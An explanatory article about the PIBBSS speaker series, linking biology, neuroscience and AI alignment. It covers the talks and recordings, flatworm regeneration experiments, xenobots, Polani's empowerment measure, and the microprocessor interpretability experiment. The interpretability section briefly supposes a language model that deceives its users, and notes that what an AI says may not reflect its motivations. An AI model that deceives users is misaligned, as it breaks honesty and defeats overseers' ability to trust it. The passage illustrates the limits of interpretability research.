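# The PIBBSS Speaker Series: talks on biology, complex systems and AI alignment

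## What is the PIBBSS Speaker Series, who has spoken and where are the recordings?

The PIBBSS Speaker Series consists of online talks in which biologists, neuroscientists, roboticists and AI safety researchers discuss how intelligent behaviour works and how one field's findings can be useful to another. The non-profit Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) began the talks in the summer of 2022 for its research fellows, and later opened them to anyone who registered. Thirteen speakers are known, the most recent of whom spoke in February 2024.

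Their common concern is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), a podcast interview with one of the speakers, distinguishes alignment from safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the full range of human abilities. It defines AGI safety as the AGI not doing something bad, and AGI alignment, which falls under safety, as the AGI doing what we want it to do. A powerful system cut off from the outside world might be safe without being aligned.

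Alignment researchers also often discuss agents. An agent is a system that people can usefully describe as acting on beliefs to reach goals, such as a person, a dog looking for its dinner or perhaps a chess program. The test is whether the description is useful, since nobody can open up a dog or a neural network and read off a list of beliefs. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask when an observer may attribute beliefs to an agent that keeps something in its surroundings under control. Nathaniel Virgo had spoken in the series on the same theme the year before.

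### The organisation and its bet

Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS and led it in its early years. Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, a profile in Ammann's own words, lists a background in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, and an affiliation with a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI* also introduces Ammann as co-founder, but neither the profile nor the interview's introduction names another founder. The organisation's first public record dates from 18 December 2021, when Adam Shimi introduced its fellowship on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. The posts collected on LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page include that introduction and Ammann's July 2024 notice of a new executive team and board.

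The organisation has since changed its name, and it recruited for 2026 as Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), "formerly PIBBSS". It still uses the old acronym for the PIBBSS Fellowship, a three-month programme that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with mentors in AI safety.

*Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, PIBBSS's review of its first summer, explains the reasoning behind both the fellowship and the talks. Several sciences already know a good deal about intelligent and complex behaviour because they can study brains, ecosystems and economies. Researchers thinking about advanced AI have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, and could draw on that knowledge. The organisers called this "the PIBBSS bet", and added that researchers must stay alert to the ways in which natural systems and AI designs differ. An embryo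 and a language model may both correct errors on the way to a result, but evolution shaped the embryo and gradient descent on human text shaped the model, so a principle that holds for the embryo may fail for the model. The organisers also said they were sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason for borrowing each idea from another field.

At a retreat near Prague that summer, participants practised double crux, a technique in which each side of a disagreement looks for the claim that would change its mind. They applied it to scientific disagreements, such as whether representations play a qualitatively different role in human and cellular cognition. Much of what the series' biologists have to offer alignment depends on the answer to that question.

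### From a fellows' seminar to public talks

In 2022 the talks were part of a twelve-week programme. Twenty fellows worked with fourteen mentors from mid-June to early September and heard a speaker roughly every two weeks, which would make about six talks. Six of the fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, ten knew about it but not about the technical discussion, and four had technical experience. Philosophers were the largest group by discipline, at about five. The next two groups, with about four fellows each, were physicists and complexity researchers, and neuroscientists and cognitive scientists.

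PIBBSS called the series a trial to find out whether talks could build intellectual and social bridges to particular lines of research. It said that if the trial went well, it might open the series to alignment researchers and neighbouring communities. It named three of that summer's speakers. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, spoke on shard theory, which proposes that a trained system's values consist of many context-dependent drives rather than one overall goal. The other two came from outside the field. Simon DeDeo spoke on the theory of explanations, and the biologist Michael Levin spoke on hierarchical agency in living systems.

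The talk by the biologist Levin is the best documented of that year. *Presentations*, Levin's list of talks, dates it to 13 July 2022 and gives the title "Intelligence Beyond the Brain", with a subtitle on morphogenesis (the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body) and basal cognition (problem-solving and memory in cells and organisms that have no brain). PIBBSS later described a Levin talk in similar terms. This was probably the same talk, since the list has only one PIBBSS entry.

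By the following year, the talks had become less regular. In *Retrospective*, their account of the 2023 fellowship, Nora and Dusan described "semi-regular speaker events" that drew on a range of fields and explored the connection to AI risk. They counted these among PIBBSS's wider efforts to build the field. The fellows had separate speaker events that summer, which introduced them to lines of research within AI safety. It is unclear whether any of the speakers in the table below spoke at those events.

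One talk in the series was a repeat of one that John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, had given at the 2023 ALIFE conference, the annual meeting of researchers who study lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry. The talk was meant to interest people who study agency in biology in the alignment problem. When readers of an online forum wanted to see it, Wentworth offered to give it again, and PIBBSS offered to host and record it. PIBBSS scheduled the repeat for 12 December 2023 at 9:30 a.m. Pacific time and posted an open Zoom link.

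Two months later, *PIBBSS Speaker events comings up in February* (DusanDNesic, 2024) announced the fullest public programme, with five talks between 13 and 23 February. PIBBSS gave a time and registration link for each talk and put fuller descriptions on its website. Four talks started at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which suits both American and European listeners. Virgo's started at 6 p.m. Pacific time, which is 11 a.m. the next day in Tokyo, where Virgo then worked. PIBBSS also offered a mailing list for news of later talks and a calendar that people could add to their own.

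It is hard to establish whether the series continued after February 2024. In its notice that month, PIBBSS said it would typically not post about future talks, so the lack of forum posts is only weak evidence that there were none. DusanDNesic's posts up to about autumn 2025 include calls for fellows, job openings and a fellows' symposium, but no speaker event after February 2024. The LessWrong collection runs to January 2026 and has no later talk either, but it also lacks the February 2024 notice, so it could easily have missed a later talk. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS mentioned semi-regular events that the programme director organised for fellows in London, but not a public series.

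For 2026, the organisation advertised its fellowship, two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, and an operations job. A February 2026 copy of the Principles of Intelligence home page, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, lists the fellowship, a programme for established researchers and a six-week residency in applied mathematics. There are no known public talks from 2025 or 2026, and no known statement that the series has ended. Talks may well have continued for people on the mailing list.

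### The talks and their recordings

The table lists every documented talk. Where no title is known, it gives the theme as PIBBSS described it. A dash in the last column means that no public link is known, though a recording may exist.

| Speaker | Field | Title or theme | Date | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | AI alignment | Shard theory | Summer 2022 | – |
| Simon DeDeo | Social and cognitive science | The theory of explanations | Summer 2022 | – |
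| Michael Levin | Developmental biology | "Intelligence Beyond the Brain" | 13 July 2022 | Probably exists (running time 1 h 53 min); link not traced |
| Josh Bongard | Robotics | Hybrid "agents" between biology, cognition and engineering | Before February 2024 | – |
| Miguel Aguilera | Complex systems, computational neuroscience | Nonequilibrium neural computation | Before February 2024 | – |
| Steve Byrnes | AGI safety, formerly physics | Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AI | Before February 2024 | – |
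| Tan Zhi-Xuan | Computer science, Bayesian models of minds | Modelling Bayesian agents of bounded rationality | Before February 2024 | – |
| John Wentworth | AI alignment, agent foundations | "AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents" | 12 December 2023 | Video on YouTube, possibly of the conference version |
| Konrad Körding | Neuroscience | "Interpretability of brains and neural networks" | 13 February 2024 | – |
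| Daniel Polani | Artificial intelligence, information theory | "Information and its Flow: a Pathway towards Intelligence" | 16 February 2024 | – |
| Nathaniel Virgo | Artificial life, mathematics | "Mathematical Perspectives on Goals and Beliefs in the Physical World" | 19 February 2024 (Pacific time) | – |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | AI alignment, agent foundations | "Creating the contexts needed to produce the concepts needed to understand minds" | 20 February 2024 | – |
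| Abram Demski | AI alignment, agent foundations | "Meaning & Agency" | 23 February 2024 | – |

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, memory or computing power. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are. Virgo's subtitle refers to an extension of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that people often summarise as saying that a good controller must model what it controls.

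The thirteen speakers cover a wide range of fields, but none is an economist. DeDeo, who works in social and decision sciences at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest. PIBBSS was interested in economics: it had named economic, legal and political theory among the disciplines it wanted for the 2022 fellowship, and about two of that year's fellows were economists. "Social and Economic Coordination" was also one of six clusters on a map of research directions that the organisers drew up from conversations with mentors. But PIBBSS judged that it had underperformed at attracting people from the theoretical social sciences, including institutional economics. A year later, Nora and Dusan reported more traction with neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory, and the list of speakers also leans towards these fields.

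When a reader of the February 2024 notice asked about recordings, PIBBSS replied that it uploads talks to its YouTube account if the speaker agrees, and that the first few from the series would follow very shortly. The account may therefore hold more talks than the table can confirm. Levin gives a running time for his talk, which suggests that it was recorded. A forum user reported that a video of Wentworth's talk was on YouTube, but this came after an attempt to get the conference recording released, so the video may show the ALIFE version rather than the PIBBSS one.

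For several other speakers the nearest substitute is a talk on the same theme to a different audience:

- Byrnes gave a talk with almost the same title to EleutherAI, an open research collective. A transcript is available as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, in which Byrnes tells listeners that the talk follows a series of blog posts, *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, and that anyone who has read them all will find it redundant.
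- Virgo spoke about good regulators and models at Sussex on 13 March 2024, three weeks after the PIBBSS date. The University of Sussex's *Sussex AI Seminar VI Nathaniel Virgo* offers the recording together with an abstract.
- Aguilera used the phrase "Nonequilibrium Neural Computation" as the title of a seminar in Germany, for which there is an abstract: Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Nonequilibrium Neural Computation* (2023).
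- Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, spoke to a group at Caltech in March 2025 about machines that model human minds in order to cooperate with people. The event page, from CAIA (2025), has a summary.

These are good guides to what the speakers think, but weaker evidence of what they told the PIBBSS audience or what the audience asked.

### Did ideas cross between fields?

The organisers have published a partial answer, in which they assess their own fellowship rather than the talks. It is still relevant to the series because the talks are based on the same assumption.

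The 2022 fellows had about eighteen projects between them. Nine dealt with conceptual foundations: four with agent foundations, three with the alignment of complex systems, and two with digital minds and brain-inspired alignment. PIBBSS estimated that roughly half of these nine gained research momentum, and attributed this to shared vocabulary. A decision theorist or complexity scientist who moves into this part of alignment can keep asking much the same kind of question as before, so the programme only had to nudge the choice of question towards something alignment researchers needed. PIBBSS acknowledged that such work helps mostly indirectly, by improving foresight about how AI will behave and by informing later research on specification and interpretability.

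Five more projects tried to apply cognitive science, evolutionary biology or statistical mechanics to prosaic alignment, the alignment of systems built with present-day machine learning. Results varied more, and the mentors were less excited by them afterwards, because fellows had to develop new concepts before they could apply the other science. Someone who wants to use evolutionary theory to explain a phenomenon in deep learning, for example, first needs to know which parts of the two processes correspond, and PIBBSS thought nobody yet understood this well enough. The successful projects mostly belonged to fellows who already knew machine learning, so it is hard to tell how much the other science contributed.

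Outsiders cannot check much of this. The review does not define "momentum", and PIBBSS chose not to discuss individual projects. When a reader asked why the post did not link to the work it praised, the organisers answered that much of it was still unpublished, in some cases because teams were continuing their work or had submitted papers. They said they left such decisions to fellows and mentors, and that the main thing to improve was the shortage of communicable output. Ten of the fourteen mentors answered a survey, and eight of those ten called the fellowship an equally good or better use of their time.

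PIBBSS said very little about the talks themselves. It called the 2022 series "a useful exercise" in testing for bridges between fields. It also credited the retreats, and to a lesser extent the speaker events, with bringing scholars together. It supported neither remark with attendance figures or an example of an idea that a listener went on to use.

In the 2023 review, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might yield nothing useful for interpretability. The fellow still thought that one neuroscientific approach, the geometry of neural populations, deserved a place beside the methods interpretability researchers already use. Nora and Dusan also reported about 170 visitors that year. These visitors attended the closing symposium, where the fellows presented their own projects, rather than the speaker series.

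PIBBSS says that by 2024 its fellows' work had moved closer to current machine learning. One of its examples is Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Clarke found that these features do not occur independently and that their co-occurrence follows a heavy-tailed pattern. PIBBSS said Clarke's background contributed methodological rigour, and did not mention any idea from biology.

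## How do cells, organisms and robots pursue goals?

Michael Levin, the biologist who spoke in the first summer, argues that a growing body solves problems. According to PIBBSS's summary, a talk by Levin presented morphogenesis as "a form of intelligent problem-solving". The talk has no known transcript, but Levin has made the same case at length elsewhere.

In *The Collective Intelligence of Morphogenesis*, Levin borrows the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as some degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means. Two magnets separated by a barrier will never go around it to meet, because they would first have to move further apart. Romeo and Juliet can plan their way around many kinds of barriers. Levin places cells somewhere in between and thinks only experiments can establish where.

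For a body, the goal is its normal anatomy, and the barriers are whatever an experimenter does to get in the way. Watching undisturbed development would prove little, since plenty of simple systems reliably produce complicated results. Levin's evidence therefore comes from interference:

- If a researcher cuts an early embryo in half, the halves grow into two normal twins.
- An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost limb from wherever the cut falls, and growth stops when the limb is complete.
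- Laura Vandenberg, in Levin's laboratory, made tadpoles with scrambled faces, some with eyes on the back of the head. If each organ simply moved a fixed distance, they should have become scrambled frogs. They became largely normal ones. The organs took unusual paths, and some overshot and came back.
- Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells. It normally takes eight to ten cells to form the wall of a kidney tubule in cross-section. Larger cells form the same tube in smaller numbers, and when the cells are enormous a single one bends around itself.

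The newts are the most interesting case because the tube forms by a different physical process. Levin also looks for basal cognition well below the level of organs. The single-celled *Lacrymaria* hunts for food without a nervous system. Levin reports that gene networks can show six kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs.

Textbooks mostly explain anatomy from the bottom up, with genes making proteins, proteins acting locally, and a body emerging as a result. Levin adds a feedback loop that, like a thermostat, reduces the difference between the current anatomy and a target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature of a house without any rewiring. If bodies work this way, they must store the target somewhere, and changing it should change what grows without changing the genes.

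### The two-headed flatworms

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) looked for the stored target for this regrowth in the voltages across the worms' cell membranes. Neighbouring cells exchange ions through channels called gap junctions, so they form a kind of electrical network.

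The team, which included Levin, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. Within half an hour they put the trunks into octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and kept them there for two or three days. The trunks then regrew in plain water until day 21. A quarter had grown a head at each end. Another 72% looked normal, and the team at first assumed that the drug had not affected them. Then they cut these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, and 23% grew two heads.

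| Worms that the team cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% two heads, 72% one head, about 3% eyeless and misshapen |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% two heads |
| Normal-looking, after earlier octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% two heads |
| Normal-looking, after earlier octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080, a drug that changes cell voltage | 102 | 34% one head |
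| Normal-looking, after earlier octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two heads |

Octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day, yet the two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads over months of cutting, until they were too small to cut, so something in the body had changed permanently. In the normal-looking worms, the change gave each fragment roughly a one-in-four chance of growing a second head, and neighbouring pieces of the same worm could turn out differently.

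The team then compared these normal-looking worms with untreated ones, using a voltage-sensitive dye. In an untreated worm, the tail cells are more negative inside than the head cells. In treated worms that later grew a second head, the tail cells' voltage resembled that of head cells. The team found no difference in markers of head tissue, an early head gene, a tail gene or the distribution of dividing stem cells. The dye only shows the outermost layers of cells, and the comparison left out treated worms that later regrew a single head, so it can't explain why three-quarters of the treated worms regrew only one.

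The reversal is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the voltage and watched what happened. They used SCH-28080, a drug that makes the inside of cells more negative. It returned about a third of the two-headed worms to one head, and those worms stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all 102 control worms stayed two-headed. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that a different drug, which shifts the voltage the other way, also produces two-headed worms, so two-headedness doesn't depend on some peculiarity of octanol.

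Two-headed worms seem to occur naturally too rarely to explain this result. Critics of another experiment, on planarians that had travelled in space, argued that such worms are less rare than the experimenters supposed. *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* cites 17 years of laboratory records covering many thousands of worms of this species, and notes that the critics' explanation would require a natural rate of about one in fifteen. Even that rate would be far below a quarter. The stored pattern may also cover more than the number of heads. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, octanol caused a different flatworm to regrow heads shaped like those of other species.

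Levin has since said that none of the tools of modern molecular genetics would reveal that a worm is going to regrow two heads. Durant and colleagues were more careful, saying they could not rule out a difference in genes they hadn't examined and thought other mechanisms for regulating genes probably played a part.

### Is this more than feedback control?

One can accept all of these results and still object to the word "intelligent". A thermostat compares a measurement with a set point and acts on the difference. If cells do something similar with anatomy, then "goal" is another name for the set point, "memory" is another name for where the body stores it, and using these words adds no explanation.

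Levin accepts much of the comparison and uses the thermostat to explain his idea. On his view, describing how intelligent a system is means saying which tools will work on it: rewiring it, resetting its set point, training it or giving it reasons. Such a claim is justified if it leads people to experiments that succeed. Levin can point to experiments on the flatworms and on frogs. *Bioelectric networks* reviews experiments in which a brief electrical signal caused frog tissue to grow a whole eye. The researchers did not know how to specify a lens or a retina, and did not need to, because the tissue supplied the details.

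This is a fair test, but it has to be comparative. An engineer with no interest in cognition could also have suggested looking for a set point and changing it. The electrical hypothesis is much older than the cognitive vocabulary. Durant and colleagues themselves quote the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who suggested that differences in electrical potential might determine which end of a fragment becomes the head. Purely mechanical models make good predictions too. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, 2019) models how signalling molecules move through the worm. The model predicted what share of fragments would regrow abnormally, including after cuts that nobody had tried. The team then made those cuts and confirmed its predictions.

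Levin's best example is probably the decision to cut the normal-looking worms again. According to Durant and colleagues, other laboratories had counted such worms as unaffected by the treatment. Someone who thinks in terms of memory has reason to suspect that a normal body might carry an altered plan. But a control engineer could say the same of a thermostat that someone has reset but that hasn't yet turned on the heating.

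The flatworm results so far support little more than a set point that researchers can rewrite. Testing whether cells can be trained would distinguish the two views better, because a thermostat can be reset but doesn't learn from experience. Levin's laboratory is building devices to train cells, aiming to condition their responses to drugs. If this works, feedback control alone will be a poor description of those cells.

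### Xenobots

Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, studies the question by building new bodies. The hybrid agents in Bongard's talk probably included xenobots, small living machines made from cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The Berggruen Institute's *Xenobots and Futures of Life* lists Bongard, Levin, Doug Blackiston and Sam Kriegman as their inventors.

For their first paper, *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), the team began by designing bodies on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm started with random bodies made of two kinds of virtual block, one passive like skin and one that contracts like heart muscle. Over many generations, it simulated how each body moved, discarded the poor performers, and made altered copies of the better ones. The team kept designs that still worked when they added noise to the simulation and that looked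 possible to build. Blackiston then took cells from early frog embryos, let them join into a clump, and shaped the clump under a microscope with fine forceps and a cauterising tool. The finished xenobots, less than a millimetre across, crept along the bottom of a dish for days, living on the yolk stored in their cells. Groups of them pushed loose particles into piles.

For *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), the team put xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells. The xenobots swam by beating tiny hairs called cilia and pushed the cells into piles. Large enough piles developed into new swimmers, which could make piles in turn. Spherical parents produced at most two generations. The evolutionary algorithm found a C-shaped parent that gathers cells more efficiently and produced up to four.

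This behavior isn't strong evidence of purpose, because a swimmer that bumps into loose cells will heap some of them up whether or not it has a goal, and a simulation of only shapes and motion was enough to improve the result. The people who set up the algorithm chose the explicit goals in both studies, speed and replication. In *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, Levin points out that no ancestor of a xenobot was ever selected for being a good xenobot. The ability to replicate in this way came from ordinary frog cells in an unfamiliar arrangement. We therefore can't learn everything a set of parts can do from its history of selection, although evolution did produce the cilia and stickiness that this form of replication depends on.

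### Empowerment: measuring what an agent can do

Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, offers a measure that applies equally to a cell, an animal or a robot. It is based on a loop in which a sensor reading influences the agent's action, and the action changes the world, which produces the next reading. In *Information and Decision-Making*, Polani (2020) describes information as a resource comparable in importance to energy, since an organism must acquire, select and process information to make any decision.

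Polani, Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment counts options in bits:

empowerment = max over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*), where I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later sensor reading, and p(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*. H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the reading when the action is unknown, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, called mutual information, is how much information the reading gives about the action. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(*a*) can give.

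For example, an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and it senses its own position. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares. Each action has one certain outcome, so H(*S* | *A*) is zero, and H(*S*) is greatest when all five squares are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent in place, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

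The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent picked its five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to make each of the two useful moves a third of the time.

If the position sensor breaks and always gives the same reading, empowerment drops to zero, even though the agent can still move. It also drops to zero if the floor carries the agent to a random square whatever it does. An agent has empowerment only if it can influence the world and detect that influence. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a box on a grid that the agent can push. Empowerment is higher near the box if the agent can see it, but the box has no effect on empowerment if the agent can't.

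The same calculation works for sequences of actions. In a ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable squares. The highest-scoring squares tend to be close, on average, to everywhere else, so an agent that looks only five steps ahead picks up something about the layout of the whole maze. But this can fail if the world changes just beyond the agent's horizon. Looking much further ahead doesn't work either, because with a hundred steps the agent can reach every square from every other, so all positions score the same and the measure gives no guidance.

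Salge and colleagues hypothesise that when organisms have no specific goal, they behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they say the evidence is not conclusive. Empowerment favours positions from which many ends are possible, rather than a particular end state like Levin's anatomical target. An agent that maximises empowerment will ignore any goal that lies somewhere with few options.

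### What the speakers infer for AI

In the 2025 talk *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, Levin's main lesson for AI concerns systems whose parts have their own goals. A body has to keep its cells working towards an anatomy that no single cell represents, which Levin describes as an alignment problem. Cancer occurs when cells stop doing so. Present-day robots don't get cancer because their parts have no goals of their own, but they also lack the flexibility that parts with goals provide. Levin also says that an animal has to reinterpret its memories for a new body, whereas computers preserve information exactly. Trained caterpillars, for example, still remember what they learned after they become moths or butterflies, although most of the brain breaks down in between and the adult moves and feeds differently.

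These are suggestions for designers, and Levin does not present an AI system that works better because of them. He also warns that even a simple sorting program does things that are not in its algorithm, so knowing an AI's code is not enough to know what it will do, and what the AI says may have little to do with its intrinsic motivations. Levin attributes such behaviour to patterns in a "platonic" space that bodies and machines give access to. The flatworm experiments do not support this idea.

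Bongard considers having a body more important than Levin does. The Berggruen Institute quotes him as saying that embodied intelligence "pushes against the world and observes how the world pushes back", which is close to Polani's loop. Levin thinks that software can do this too, in spaces that people are bad at noticing, and says that three-dimensional bodies are not the way to reach AGI. At the Foresight Institute's September 2025 event, *Embodied Natural Intelligence vs Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, the two discussed what artificial systems are missing.

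Polani's work has the most direct application. When two agents share a world, sometimes one can gain empowerment only at the other's expense, so a robot that maximised its own might leave people with fewer options. Salge and Polani (2017) propose in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot should look after the empowerment of the person it works with as well as its own. Being injured or trapped reduces a person's options, so the robot has a reason to prevent harm. It also has a reason not to be overprotective, since that would restrict the person too. The robot doesn't need to understand human language to do this. The paper demonstrates the idea only in simple scenarios.

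Other researchers have built on this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment with a robot present and lets the person react to events along the way, which the original version did not. It also notes that a figure in bits strictly describes what someone could achieve over many repeated uses of the same situation; people often face a situation only once.

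*Active Inference* (2026) uses empowerment to grade an AI system's agency. Its example is an agent in a maze with cheese down one arm and a cue that reveals which arm. The agent starts with 1 bit of empowerment. Going straight down an arm reduces this to zero, because every further action leads to the same observation, while consulting the cue first raises it to 1.58 bits. These figures describe what the agent could do, regardless of its preferences. If the calculation includes preferences, an agent that loves cheese always scores zero, because it would only ever choose one thing.

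## What can brain research contribute to AI alignment?

A researcher can calculate an agent's empowerment without knowing how the agent works inside. Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a PIBBSS talk, titled "Interpretability of brains and neural networks", on what we can learn by looking inside. The talk has no known abstract, but it may have dealt mostly with cause and effect, since clip.africa's *causality in neuroscience and beyond* lists a PIBBSS recording of Körding called "causality in brains". Wu Tsai Neuro's *Causality in neuroscience*, written for a Stanford talk on the same theme, describes his current research question as how we can know how things work when we can't run randomised experiments.

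Körding's best-known contribution to interpretability is an experiment on a system that engineers already understood completely.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate every transistor and wire. No neuroscientist has data this good about a brain. The chip's three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, but each one started up and ran for ten simulated seconds.

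Neuroscientists often work out what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, jamming them "on" one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
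| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.)

Each transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that circuit while starting up. The second row therefore doesn't show that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong, and testing other games would give a different list. The experiment did identify real causes, since jamming the transistor stops the game, but this reveals very little about what the transistor does.

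The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to particular images, but none of the five examples shown directly set brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal helps to predict another, correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. For Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also compressed all the transistors' activity into six patterns. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing, but they didn't explain how the chip computes anything.

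An electrical engineering student can explain the chip in levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions one after another. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even from complete data. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had had a theory that led them to look for adders.

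Brains differ from chips in many ways, and Jonas and Kording say we should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules. But most of the differences Jonas and Kording list, such as the chip's single type of transistor and its lack of randomness, should have made the chip easier to understand. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls their result "sobering" and questions whether examining the processor is the best way to find the processes that govern behaviour.

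According to the Juan Benet Podcast, Körding now thinks the most promising approach is to read the brain's wiring, down to the molecular detail of each connection, and then simulate it. This is consistent with the 2017 result, in which the wiring diagram made an exact simulation possible, although the simulation did not by itself explain how the system worked.

### Has interpretability escaped the warning?

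People who study artificial neural networks have the same advantages that Jonas and Kording had. They can read every connection, record all the activity and interfere with any part. Even so, Adolfi's *On the integration of interpretability theory and experiment* describes modern AI systems as "architecturally transparent and yet mechanistically opaque".

Interpretability researchers can also choose inputs that isolate one computation, as Jonas and Kording wished to do. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is much better evidence than a lesion, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer, whereas jamming a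 transistor only shows that something breaks. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each success explained one answer to one prompt.

Alignment researchers want to know, more generally, what a system is trying to do. Huth (2026), in *Interpretability in Neuroscience*, explains the difficulty using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its parts carry out the procedure. Researchers can observe a network's representations, which belong to the middle level, but Huth treats it as an open question how to infer the system's goal from them. For example, we could fully understand how a model finds state capitals without knowing whether it would deceive its users.

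Neuroscience's clearest contribution to AI alignment so far is the standard that researchers should test a method on a system they already understand before trusting it on one they don't. Lindsay (2023), a neuroscientist at New York University, suggests that neuroscientists in turn borrow interpretability methods from AI research and use artificial networks to test whether a change in neural activity could cause an observed change in behaviour.

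### Aguilera: networks that run in one direction

Miguel Aguilera, of the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics in Bilbao, gave a PIBBSS talk on "Nonequilibrium Neural Computation". Aguilera studies a property of a network's activity as a whole. A film of a system at equilibrium looks the same forwards and backwards, but a film of a living thing doesn't, partly because of how its components influence each other.

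In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each either on or off. B copies A, while A does the opposite of B. If both start on, A switches off, then B switches off, then A switches on, then B switches on, and the cycle repeats. In a film of this played backwards, B would switch off first. A viewer could tell which way the film was running because the connections are asymmetric, meaning that A's effect on B differs from B's effect on A. If each unit copied the other, with some randomness, the forward and backward films would be statistically identical.

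Entropy production measures how different the two films are. For a network in a steady state, it is

σ = average of ln [ P(sequence) / P(same sequence reversed) ]

where P is the probability that the network produces the sequence. Suppose that noise makes the two-unit network step forwards round its cycle nine times in ten, and backwards once in ten. Each step then produces 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 units of entropy. If the network stepped either way equally often, the figure would be zero. In a physical system coupled to a heat bath, entropy production also corresponds to heat given off to the surroundings. For recordings of brain activity, it is safer to read it simply as a measure of irreversibility.

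In *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of the asymmetric Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Aguilera, Igarashi and Shimazaki (2022) calculated entropy production exactly for an infinitely large network with random, asymmetric connections. They varied how strongly the units influence each other relative to noise, and how much the connections differ from one another.

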